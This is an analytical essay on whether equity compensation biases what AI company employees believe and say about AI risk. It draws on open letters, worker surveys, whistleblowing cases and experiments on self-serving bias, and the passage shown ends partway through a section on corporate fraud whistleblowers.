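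A tender offer led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion, was in its final stages and could have closed the next month, according to The Information. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. That night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had a financial reason to want him reinstated, and nearly everyone signed, as one would expect given that incentive.

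But one signature could hardly decide whether Altman returned, so an employee who cared only about money had little to gain by adding her name to a list of 600. Threatening to move to Microsoft also required little sacrifice. Staff would have lost their unvested units by moving, and perhaps made the rest worthless, but nobody had to move once the board gave in.

Employees had other reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and his dismissal looked arbitrary because the board wouldn't explain it. The signers also complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. An employee with no equity might object to that as strongly as one with $5 million of it. Some may have signed because their colleagues expected it. Aschenbrenner, who refused, said staff were under pressure to sign. He agreed the board should resign but objected to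 details of the letter.

The pressure from colleagues may have come partly from their shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that self-censorship matters more when all staff gain from a rise in the company's value. Employees have a reason to discourage an objection that could cost them money, even when the colleague raising it owns no shares.

Most people would have signed under any of these explanations, so the number of signatures isn't evidence for one over another. It would help to know whether employees with nothing to sell signed less often. OpenAI had a twelve-month cliff at the time, so nobody who joined in 2023 would have had any vested equity. Aschenbrenner, who didn't sign, was one of these recent hires, but fewer than 70 people refused in total, so most of the other recent hires probably signed.

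### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* gives this breakdown:

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
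| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves. They added that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
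2. They will give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first commitment protects only vested equity. A company could honor that commitment and still fire an employee for criticizing the company in an interview, and she would lose her unvested shares.

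If equity deters speech, current employees would be likely to avoid signing the letter on the right to warn, or to sign it anonymously. That was the pattern at OpenAI, where only four current employees signed, all anonymously, although more than 700 had signed a letter supporting their chief executive seven months earlier. The only current employee who signed by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, where the value of a researcher's shares depends less on the AI business. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and signed because he thought the right itself was important.

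Fear of dismissal could produce the same pattern even if employees held no equity, since a dismissed researcher also loses her salary, colleagues and access to the most advanced models. Other employees disagreed with the letter. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that the fourth commitment would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He said AI companies had long let their staff voice concerns about the technology publicly, as long as they kept company secrets.

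Fear of dismissal is a weaker explanation for why the two former employees stayed anonymous, because OpenAI could no longer fire them. It had also promised twelve days earlier not to cancel their vested units. But they may still have worried about being unable to sell those units, because CNBC did not report the company's new rules on tender offers until later that month. They may also have been thinking of their next employer.

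### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 far more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees had signed by the day after its release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and 1,324 had signed by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

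Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly accepted that the government might one day need to slow down their work, when Anthropic was four months from listing its shares and OpenAI had filed to list the month before. This counts against the claim that equity keeps AI staff from saying anything that might hurt their company's value.

But the employees' managers also supported the letter. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. OpenAI endorsed it too, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that AI progress might become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Employees therefore had little reason to fear being fired for signing.

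Signing also cost shareholders less than calling for their own company to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a game in which each player does badly by cooperating alone, even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. A company that pauses alone can lose customers and staff to its rivals. If they all slow down together, each can keep its position and spend less on computing. Suppose Joan, the invented employee with $10 million of equity, considers three possibilities:

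| Event | Assumed fall in her company's value | Cost to Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Her company pauses alone | 20% | $2 million |
| All the leading companies slow down together | 5% | $500,000 |
| The letter adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a joint slowdown | 0.5% on average | $50,000 |

Joan's signature adds almost nothing to the letter's effect, so signing costs her far less than $50,000. The 5 percent is a guess. It could be too low if the slowdown covered only American companies and Chinese companies took their customers, or too high if a joint slowdown protected the leading companies from newer competitors.

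Employees would take a greater risk by signing a letter that conflicted with their company's plans. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept a US government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This letter is better evidence that employees who hold shares will oppose their employers, though a single government contract probably has little effect on either company's value.

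Most staff did not sign "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers came from several companies, and together they numbered only a quarter as many people as Anthropic alone employed. The others may have feared for their shares, disagreed with the statement or never got around to signing.

### Serving staff who agreed with Coxon

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 led other employees to speak under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger the day after he announced it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger credited Anthropic with an honest effort but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI reliably do what people intend, and wasn't clearly on course to find one. Hubinger wrote this ten weeks before the listing, when a shareholder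 had good reason to keep such doubts private.

The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. These statements suggest that equity doesn't make it impossible to criticize an employer. But Hubinger's job is to think about these dangers, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to punish him for a concern that it would soon describe to investors in its prospectus. He also didn't ask Anthropic to stop on its own.

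Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, which gives a rough check on whether shares had made him complacent. A survey by AI Impacts, which polls AI researchers, asked 1,489 people about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hubinger is therefore at least as worried as the typical respondent, though only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and he might have been even more worried without shares.

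Private messages at Anthropic are better evidence about speech. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote in a group chat after Coxon quit, adding that it was "just public-facing now". Another wrote that he had taken the group chat public. At least some staff had evidently held these beliefs for a while without saying them in public. This gap existed by March 2024, when *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report that found significant private concern among workers at leading AI companies.

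The messages don't show why people had kept quiet, and two reported explanations would also apply to people without shares. Connor Leahy, who lobbies for AI regulation at the nonprofit ControlAI, told reporters that these people had been afraid of seeming alarmist. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that employees at Google DeepMind in London blame legally binding limits on what they can say.

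Asking employees about their motives helps only a little. After Coxon quit, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published interviews with twelve current and former AI company staff. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there reduced the danger. He may be right, but someone whose shares had biased him could say the same just as sincerely. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. The only one from Anthropic had already left the company.

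### Departures before and after share sales

If equity keeps people in their jobs, departures should be rare just before a share sale and rise once staff have been paid. The date of the sale should matter less to people who stay because they believe in the mission.

OpenAI's 2023 tender offer went ahead in early 2024, so several of the safety researchers who left in the six months to May could have sold shares first. That fits the prediction, but those months also followed the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, which gave people who distrusted him a separate reason to leave. No public record shows which of the researchers sold.

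Coxon and Ho both left before they could benefit from a listing. Anthropic's low turnover before its listing fits both explanations. On the day the shares began trading, Palazzolo asked whether many employees would now leave, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* It is too early to answer, because staff could sell only 10 percent of their holdings that day. They will be able to sell a larger portion after the annual results, which will be a better test.

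Even a wave of departures would be ambiguous, because some people would leave to start companies or retire. Only those who then criticized Anthropic would suggest that their shares had kept them quiet. On 24 November, five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported growing alarm at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff felt freer to speak once they could sell, because OpenAI's employees had received no such payout that month and staff at both companies had been raising similar fears since the summer.

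### Surveys of AI employees

In a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers, 82 percent said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). More than half said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting, and 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist.

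These figures suggest that equity discourages some people from speaking even inside their companies. They are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because "AI workers" could include people at many other kinds of company. The survey measured whether people said they feared losing equity, but comparing employees would also require data on how much equity they held. It also could not detect whether shares affected people's judgment, because it asked only about concerns they already had.

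AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University. Only staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. To identify impostors, the researchers include questions about small details that only insiders would know. They also ask what stops people from speaking up, but their published list of topics doesn't mention equity. AIWI plans to publish a report.

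On its website, AIWI also documents 22 cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, 16 of them (73 percent) anonymously. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers cases from other industries, where only 13 percent of whistleblowers reported anonymously. AI employees may have more to lose, but researchers probably find it easier to study whistleblowers whose names are public, which would lower the 13 percent figure. Whistleblowing harmed careers in about half of those 30 cases, so people without valuable shares also had reason to fear speaking up.

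### Telling the effect of shares from belief in the mission

Comparing Anthropic's richest employees with its newest ones would not show how holding shares affects their views on AI. The richest mostly joined early, when most recruits came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If they worry more about AI than recent hires do, the beliefs they arrived with could explain the difference, even if their shares have made them less worried than they would otherwise be. The company also selects for belief in its mission. Weinberg reports that Amodei told investors it turns down very talented people who don't fit its culture.

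A jump in the share price could give researchers the comparison they need, between employees who are alike except for their shares. Suppose an AI company gives each new engineer RSUs worth $600,000, and a funding round on 1 March raises the share price from $10 to $30. Someone hired in February gets 60,000 RSUs, while someone hired in March gets 20,000. If the price later reaches $80, the first grant is worth $4.8 million and the second $1.6 million. The two groups joined weeks apart and probably had similar beliefs when they arrived.

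Researchers could then ask both groups the same questions in private and count who criticizes the company in public:

| February hires, compared with March hires | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They are less worried in private | Equity affects judgment |
| They are equally worried in private but criticize the company less | Equity affects speech |
| They answer and speak alike | The extra $3.2 million makes little difference |

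The last result wouldn't show that equity has no effect, because $1.6 million may already be enough to sway people. Researchers would also need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of worried employees from 40 to 30 percent. Anthropic grew by roughly 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so researchers would have to include nearly everyone hired in the two months before the price jump and the two months after it.

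Comparing the views of Anthropic employees hired just before and just after 17 May 2024 would also help to test whether generous employees favor fast development because they want more to give away. Employees hired before that date can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Those hired later can pledge only a quarter, and the company matches those one for one. With $10 million of vested shares, an employee hired before the cutoff could direct $20 million to charity, while one hired after it could direct $5 million.

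Researchers could also compare what the same employees say before and after a share sale. An employee's belief in the mission is unlikely to change on the day a lock-up ends, so a sudden rise in criticism would suggest that money had held people back. Researchers would also need to count complaints made inside the company, because three-quarters of people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem internally, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*.

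Companies have the best records of grants and sales, but an anonymous survey could collect rougher data without their help. It could ask employees when they joined, how much of their wealth is in their employer's shares and how much of that they would lose by resigning. Offering broad ranges as answers would make respondents harder to identify.

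## Experiments on whether a stake changes judgment

Experiments can separate the effect of a stake from the beliefs people already held, because the experimenter assigns each person a side in a dispute or a financial stake. If people then reach conclusions that favor their own interests, they show self-serving bias. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence differently because they want a particular answer to be true.

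Many of these experiments also pay people for accurate answers that only the experimenter sees. Someone who pretended to agree with her own side would lose money, so her answer is fairly good evidence of what she believes. Researchers can therefore study effects on judgment separately from effects on what people say.

### A lawsuit seen from both sides

In an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, pairs of people negotiated over a real lawsuit from Texas. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had read them too. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides, describes the procedure:

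1. Each person guessed how much a judge who had read the same material awarded the motorcyclist. A guess within $5,000 of the right answer earned $1. Each also said what settlement a neutral person would think fair.
2. The pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Each five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees.
3. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.
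4. Afterward, each person rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses in this series of experiments were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

That pattern doesn't show that bias caused the disputes, because stubborn people might both guess in their own favor and refuse to compromise. So the 1995 experiment varied when people learned which side they would play. Some learned before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it, guessed the award and judged what was fair. The pairs who learned late settled more often.

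By the time they negotiated, everyone knew their side, stood to gain the same money and had the same reasons to bluff. The groups differed only in whether people knew their side while they were reading and making their guesses. People probably find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to abandon an unbiased estimate they have already made. Someone who knows she is the motorcyclist can dwell on the testimony that helps her and pass quickly over the rest, without deciding to be unfair. Autor notes that once the researchers allowed for differences in what people believed about the case, when they had learned their side no longer seemed to matter.

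The effect of timing doesn't prove that all of the bias arises during reading, because people who learned their side late had also committed themselves to a guess, which may have kept them moderate. Either way, an AI employee is in the position of those who learned early, since she usually has a financial stake in the company before she reads her first test result.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. As in the original, people who knew their side before reading settled less often, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, but it seems to support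 the direction of the effect while casting doubt on its size.

Babcock and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted toward their grades, and told everyone at the start which side they were on. Before guessing the award, half the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Ordinary pairs (26) | Pairs who listed weaknesses (23) |
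|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The gap in the ordinary pairs was about 70 percent of the judge's actual award. It nearly vanished when students had to think about the evidence against their own side, which suggests that they had been neglecting that evidence rather than lying about their guesses. But they also read in their instructions that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, and some may have lowered their expectations for that reason.

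Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier work, telling people about the bias did not reduce it. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

### Believing a case after arguing it

People can also come to believe a case by preparing to argue it. Spamann (2024) assigned law students to opposite sides of a mock Supreme Court argument and asked who would win. More than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those representing the respondent. The share among students who played judges was in between. The bias appeared after 40 minutes or less of work, although the students had no financial stake in the outcome.

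Spamann's results complicate the explanation based on timing. Some students learned their side five days ahead, before they had read about the relevant law, while others learned it only 30 minutes before a ten-minute argument. The second group was more biased, although biased reading alone should have made the first group more biased. Perhaps half an hour of hurried preparation leaves a student thinking mostly of arguments for her own side, while five days gives her time to notice the other side's best points.

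Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied people who debate as a hobby at international competitions, where sides are assigned at random. Debaters became more confident in their side and shifted their beliefs about the relevant facts toward it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

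People may favor an assigned side without having to argue for it. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study by Simon and others in which people were assigned roles in a case that a judge had supposedly already decided. They expected to help the judge draft an opinion later. Their own verdicts still leaned toward their assigned side, and their view of the evidence shifted to fit.

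An engineer who spends a week preparing the case for releasing a model may therefore believe in it more by the end, even if she owns no shares. This makes it hard to attribute the optimism of AI staff to equity, because most employees have both a side to defend and a financial stake, and all of these experiments show that having a side can affect people's judgment even without a stake.

### Paying for an unbiased answer

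In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate a conflict of interest's effect on people's private judgments from its effect on their public statements. They also tested whether people could disregard their side when paid to do so.

Researchers recruited 112 people and divided them into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company that was up for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

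The researchers ran a similar experiment with another 112 people, this time paying every agent a flat $9. The agents' private valuations in both were far apart:

| | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' pay varied | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |
| All agents received a flat fee | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million |

So the agents apparently believed their biased valuations. They knew that their side had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, and sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $890,000. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the second experiment, 57 percent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors,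 but only 25 percent were.

The first experiment compared three ways of paying agents. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favor, which is the closest of the three to owning shares. The rest received $3 and whatever their client chose to give them afterward, up to $10.

Pay affected what agents told their clients. About half of the agents in the first two groups endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with 17 percent of those who depended on the client's goodwill. Most of the others in that group suggested revisions, two-thirds of which made the client's position more extreme. But pay had no statistically significant effect on the agents' private valuations, which seemed to depend on which side they were on.

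This is probably the most relevant experiment for equity, but its results are easy to overstate. Each combination of side and pay had only about nine agents, and their valuations varied widely. If paying agents by results had widened the gap by $5 million, a comparison with the flat-fee agents would have had roughly a one in five chance of detecting it. The private valuations also could not affect the price, so agents paid by results gained nothing from them. The experiment shows that people can become biased without a financial stake, but not that a stake adds no further bias.

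Moore and colleagues suggest one reason why money might affect judgment less than loyalty does. Someone who takes a side for money can tell herself that she did it for the money, without changing her beliefs. If she can't explain it that way, she has to find another reason, and the easiest is that her side is right. If they are correct, an AI employee who thinks of her work as a well-paid job may judge the company more clearly than a colleague who owns just as many shares but thinks she is there for the mission.

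The researchers also gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases in which the rules did not clearly settle whether a company's accounts were acceptable. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the second.

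The difference is modest, and there was no statistically significant difference in how favorably the auditors would have valued the disputed items themselves. But the auditors had reasons to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. The client was also imaginary and offered no fees or future business, so a real one might have swayed them more.

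### When people own the asset

Other experiments give people a financial stake but no client or side to argue for. Guy Mayraz asked people to forecast prices from charts of past prices. Everyone earned more for an accurate forecast, but some also gained if the price turned out high and others if it turned out low. Those who gained from high prices made higher forecasts than those who gained from low prices, which is direct evidence that a financial stake can bias judgment even when people have no case to argue.

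Evidence on how owners learn from news gives the idea less support. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas found in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021) that owners overreact to both good and bad news about what they own. The details and figures below come from their 2019 draft.

People on a crowdsourcing website chose three of six imaginary assets to buy, with no information to tell them apart. In each of 15 rounds, every asset rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent, and each had its own fixed chance of rising. People watched all six and estimated each one's chance of rising in every round, whether or not they owned it. They earned money if their own assets did well and a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen estimate was within five percentage points of the true chance.

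This setup has a correct answer. Suppose that someone's starting beliefs are equivalent to having already seen *a* rises and *b* falls. After *u* actual rises and *d* actual falls, she should put the chance of another rise at

(*a* + *u*) / (*a* + *b* + *u* + *d*)

If she starts with *a* = *b* = 1, which treats every possible chance as equally likely, then after ten rises and five falls she should say 11/17, or about 65 percent. The formula does not depend on whether she owns the asset or on the order of the rises and falls.

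People came close to this standard for assets they didn't own. For assets they did own, they leaned too heavily on recent price changes:

| Asset's return so far | Owners' estimate compared with non-owners' |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | 5.2 points higher |
| 0 to 20% | No clear difference |
| Below 0 | 1.9 points lower |

Owners of falling assets were more pessimistic about them than non-owners were. This is evidence against wishful thinking as the main explanation, because it would have made owners more optimistic whether their assets were rising or falling. Hartzmark and colleagues think owners overreact to news because they pay more attention to what they own. Participants who were asked only about assets they didn't own, and so concentrated on those assets, overreacted to news about them in the same way.

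The estimates come from 410 of the 598 people who finished. The researchers dropped people whose estimates didn't rise with prices, reasoning that they probably hadn't understood the task. Including everyone gave the same general pattern with more noise.

A second experiment used phone chargers and real Amazon ratings. Before seeing the ratings, owners wanted about $5.50 more to give up a charger than other people would pay for one. Good reviews roughly doubled that gap and bad reviews eliminated it, as Chicago Booth Review's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own* also reports.

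Barron (2021) tested whether people give good news about a financial prize more weight than bad news, and found that they don't. On average, they updated their beliefs close to the Bayesian standard. Individuals varied a lot, but he found no sizable group that favored good news. This is evidence against the kind of self-deception in Bénabou's model, at least when only money is at stake.

These findings can probably be reconciled with the earlier ones. The lawsuit, the company valuation and the accounting cases all required people to interpret ambiguous evidence, and Mayraz's price charts also left room for interpretation. In the studies by Barron and by Hartzmark and colleagues, each piece of news was clearly good or bad. People may find it easier to fool themselves about which of two witnesses is more believable than about whether a price is falling. The experiments also differ in other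 ways, so this explanation fits the results but is still a guess.

If the guess is right, it matters which question an AI employee is answering. She may judge realistically whether a rival's product is taking customers from her company, because the sales figures are clear. Deciding whether a strange result in a safety test comes from a dangerous tendency or a badly written test is much more like the lawsuit.

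Overreaction could still make employees too optimistic about the business. Anthropic's share price rose almost fifteenfold in the 20 months to its listing. An owner who gives too much weight to recent news would be too optimistic after that rise and too pessimistic after a crash. If employees overreact this way, their confidence in the company should swing more with the share price than outsiders' confidence does, which a survey could check.

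### From ten dollars to ten million

The experiments involve very little money. The driver in the lawsuit had $10 to bargain with, while Joan, the invented employee from earlier sections, has $10 million in equity. The bias in the lawsuit probably came mostly from the side people were on, and the money may have contributed very little, so the result doesn't imply that $10 million would bias Joan enormously. Nobody has run an experiment with stakes like hers, so the results don't show how bias grows with the size of a holding.

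Larger stakes can also make people more careful if they lose money by being wrong. Joan's equity gives her that incentive on some questions. If she misjudges whether the company's next product will sell, for example, she may keep shares that she should have sold. Her equity gives her much less reason to be careful about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because she may never discover a mistake in time to profit from correcting it. People in the laboratory could expect the experimenter to check their answers, but an evaluator who wrongly decides that an ambiguous result is harmless may never learn of the mistake.

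Some evidence comes from people with more at stake. Autor describes a survey of union and school district representatives, who bargain over teachers' pay by pointing to what comparable districts pay. Babcock and colleagues cite it as evidence that experienced negotiators are also self-serving, and that this is related to failed negotiations. But as Autor points out, the survey was not an experiment, and negotiators may have named convenient districts as a tactic, without believing they were comparable. Research described by Carnegie Mellon University on how medical and financial professionals judge conflict-of-interest policies also found motivated bias among financial planners. These people had careers to protect, though probably not fortunes comparable to those of early Anthropic staff.

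The effect of time is harder to assess. Spamann's students became biased in under an hour, so Joan has had more than enough time to become biased too. Over several years she will have defended the company to friends, recruits and perhaps reporters, much as students in the debating experiment defended their assigned side. She will also have seen the company make mistakes, and the laboratory studies are too short to show whether this gradually corrects a bias or whether she learns to explain the mistakes away.

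The most important difference may be that Joan chose her side. Equity pay tends to attract people already optimistic about the company, and an experiment that removes this selection can't show how much of the staff's optimism comes from it.

Choosing an investment may also make people slower to learn about it. In a thesis at Central European University, Krusper (2022) compared people who chose some of their investments with people who received them. Those who had chosen responded less to later price changes, whether the news was good or bad. Hartzmark and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results didn't depend on whether people had chosen their assets. If Krusper is right, an employee who picked her company after long thought could be equally slow to notice that it had become more reckless or that it had improved.

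Joan also has some control over which evidence she sees. Everyone in the lawsuit experiment read the same 27 pages, but a safety evaluator decides what to test next and when to stop. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which people played detectives investigating a mock theft of $100. Some heard beforehand that 80 percent of suspects were guilty, others that 20 percent were, and this strongly affected whom they judged guilty after questioning. Other people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40 percent of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30 percent when the detective had expected innocence, although a difference of that size could be chance. The detectives' expectations may have shaped the evidence in a way that misled even neutral listeners.

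An evaluator who expects her company's model to be safe could do something similar by asking it easy questions. A colleague reviewing her report would see only the answers she collected. Bias could therefore be worse at an AI company than in the laboratory, whether it comes from her shares, her loyalty or the beliefs she held before joining.

An experiment closer to the real situation would give safety evaluators an ambiguous set of test results, telling a random half that the model came from their own employer and the other half that it came from a competitor. If evaluators were more lenient toward their own company's model, that would show bias, but the cause could be loyalty rather than equity. Equity would be the likelier cause if the leniency were greater among those who had received more shares only because of when they were hired, like the February and March engineers described earlier.

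## Studies of stock-paid employees in other industries

Economists have also studied people who held real shares in their employers, often for years. But nobody assigned those shares at random, so companies that pay heavily in stock may differ from others in ways that explain what their employees say or believe. Most of the research on what employees say concerns accounting fraud, because lawsuits and investigations often later reveal what happened and whether anyone inside reported it.

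### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

The closest study to the AI case is by Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. It covers stock options for "rank and file" staff, meaning employees below the top executives. The sample had 784 cases from 1996 to 2011 in which shareholders sued over alleged misreporting, involving 663 companies. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the control group was every other company in a standard database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

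| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |

Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37 percent of their stock during the misreporting, compared with 2.44 percent at companies where nobody did. Staff already held options on 3.47 percent of the stock at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14 percent at those without one.

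Call and colleagues conclude that managers use options to discourage whistleblowing and that this works. Misreporting usually props up the share price, which makes staff options more valuable. Suppose an accountant has options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 and the shares trade at $25, so she stands to gain $5,000. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A fall of that size would take the share price to $20 and wipe out her gain.

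### Other reasons for the larger grants

Managers may grant more options during a fraud for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. Misreporting tends to raise a company's valuation, and *Market Valuation and Employee Stock Options* (Zhang, 2004) found that companies with high market valuations grant more options to their employees.

Call and colleagues compare the accused companies with their own grants in other years as well as with the control group. This helps remove permanent differences between companies, which seem to be large. Before the misreporting began, the accused companies were already granting 0.55 percentage points more than the control companies, nearly two-thirds of the gap during the misreporting. Only the rise from 2.17 to 2.49 percent needs an explanation specific to those years. But comparing a company with itself doesn't remove the effect of a share price that was inflated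 only during the fraud.

A high share price would not automatically raise these figures, because they are based on shares rather than dollars. If the price rose by 50 percent and a company kept spending the same amount on options, its grants would fall from 2.17 to about 1.45 percent of the stock. To reach 2.49 percent, it would have to increase the dollar value of its grants by 72 percent. So the rival explanation requires managers to become much more generous when the price is high, as Zhang's findings suggest some do.

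Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, tested this kind of explanation for a related pattern. They found that companies manage their reported earnings more when they increase staff options, and that overvalued shares did not explain the link. This makes the rival explanation for Call and colleagues' result somewhat less plausible, although the two studies measured different things.

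Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they can't observe why employees did or didn't speak. A published commentary, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects. For instance, it is unclear why a manager would buy silence this way. At a company worth $2 billion with 5,000 employees, the rise from 2.17 to 2.49 percent would give each person options on an extra $1,280 of stock. A manager hiding misreporting would do better to give much more to the few finance employees who could see it.

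Whether options keep employees quiet matters more for AI companies than why managers grant them, because options could have that effect even if managers only meant them to attract staff. The evidence for the effect is the difference between misreporting companies with and without a whistleblower, which has other possible causes. Young, small companies often grant options on a larger share of their stock, and they have fewer employees who could report anything. Athens CEO also reports that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock. Such a culture could silence people by itself.

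The study also can't distinguish employees who recognized a fraud and kept quiet from employees who persuaded themselves that the accounts were fine. Options may have affected employees' willingness to speak up, their judgment of the accounts, or both.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed about 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent and the SEC about 7 percent.

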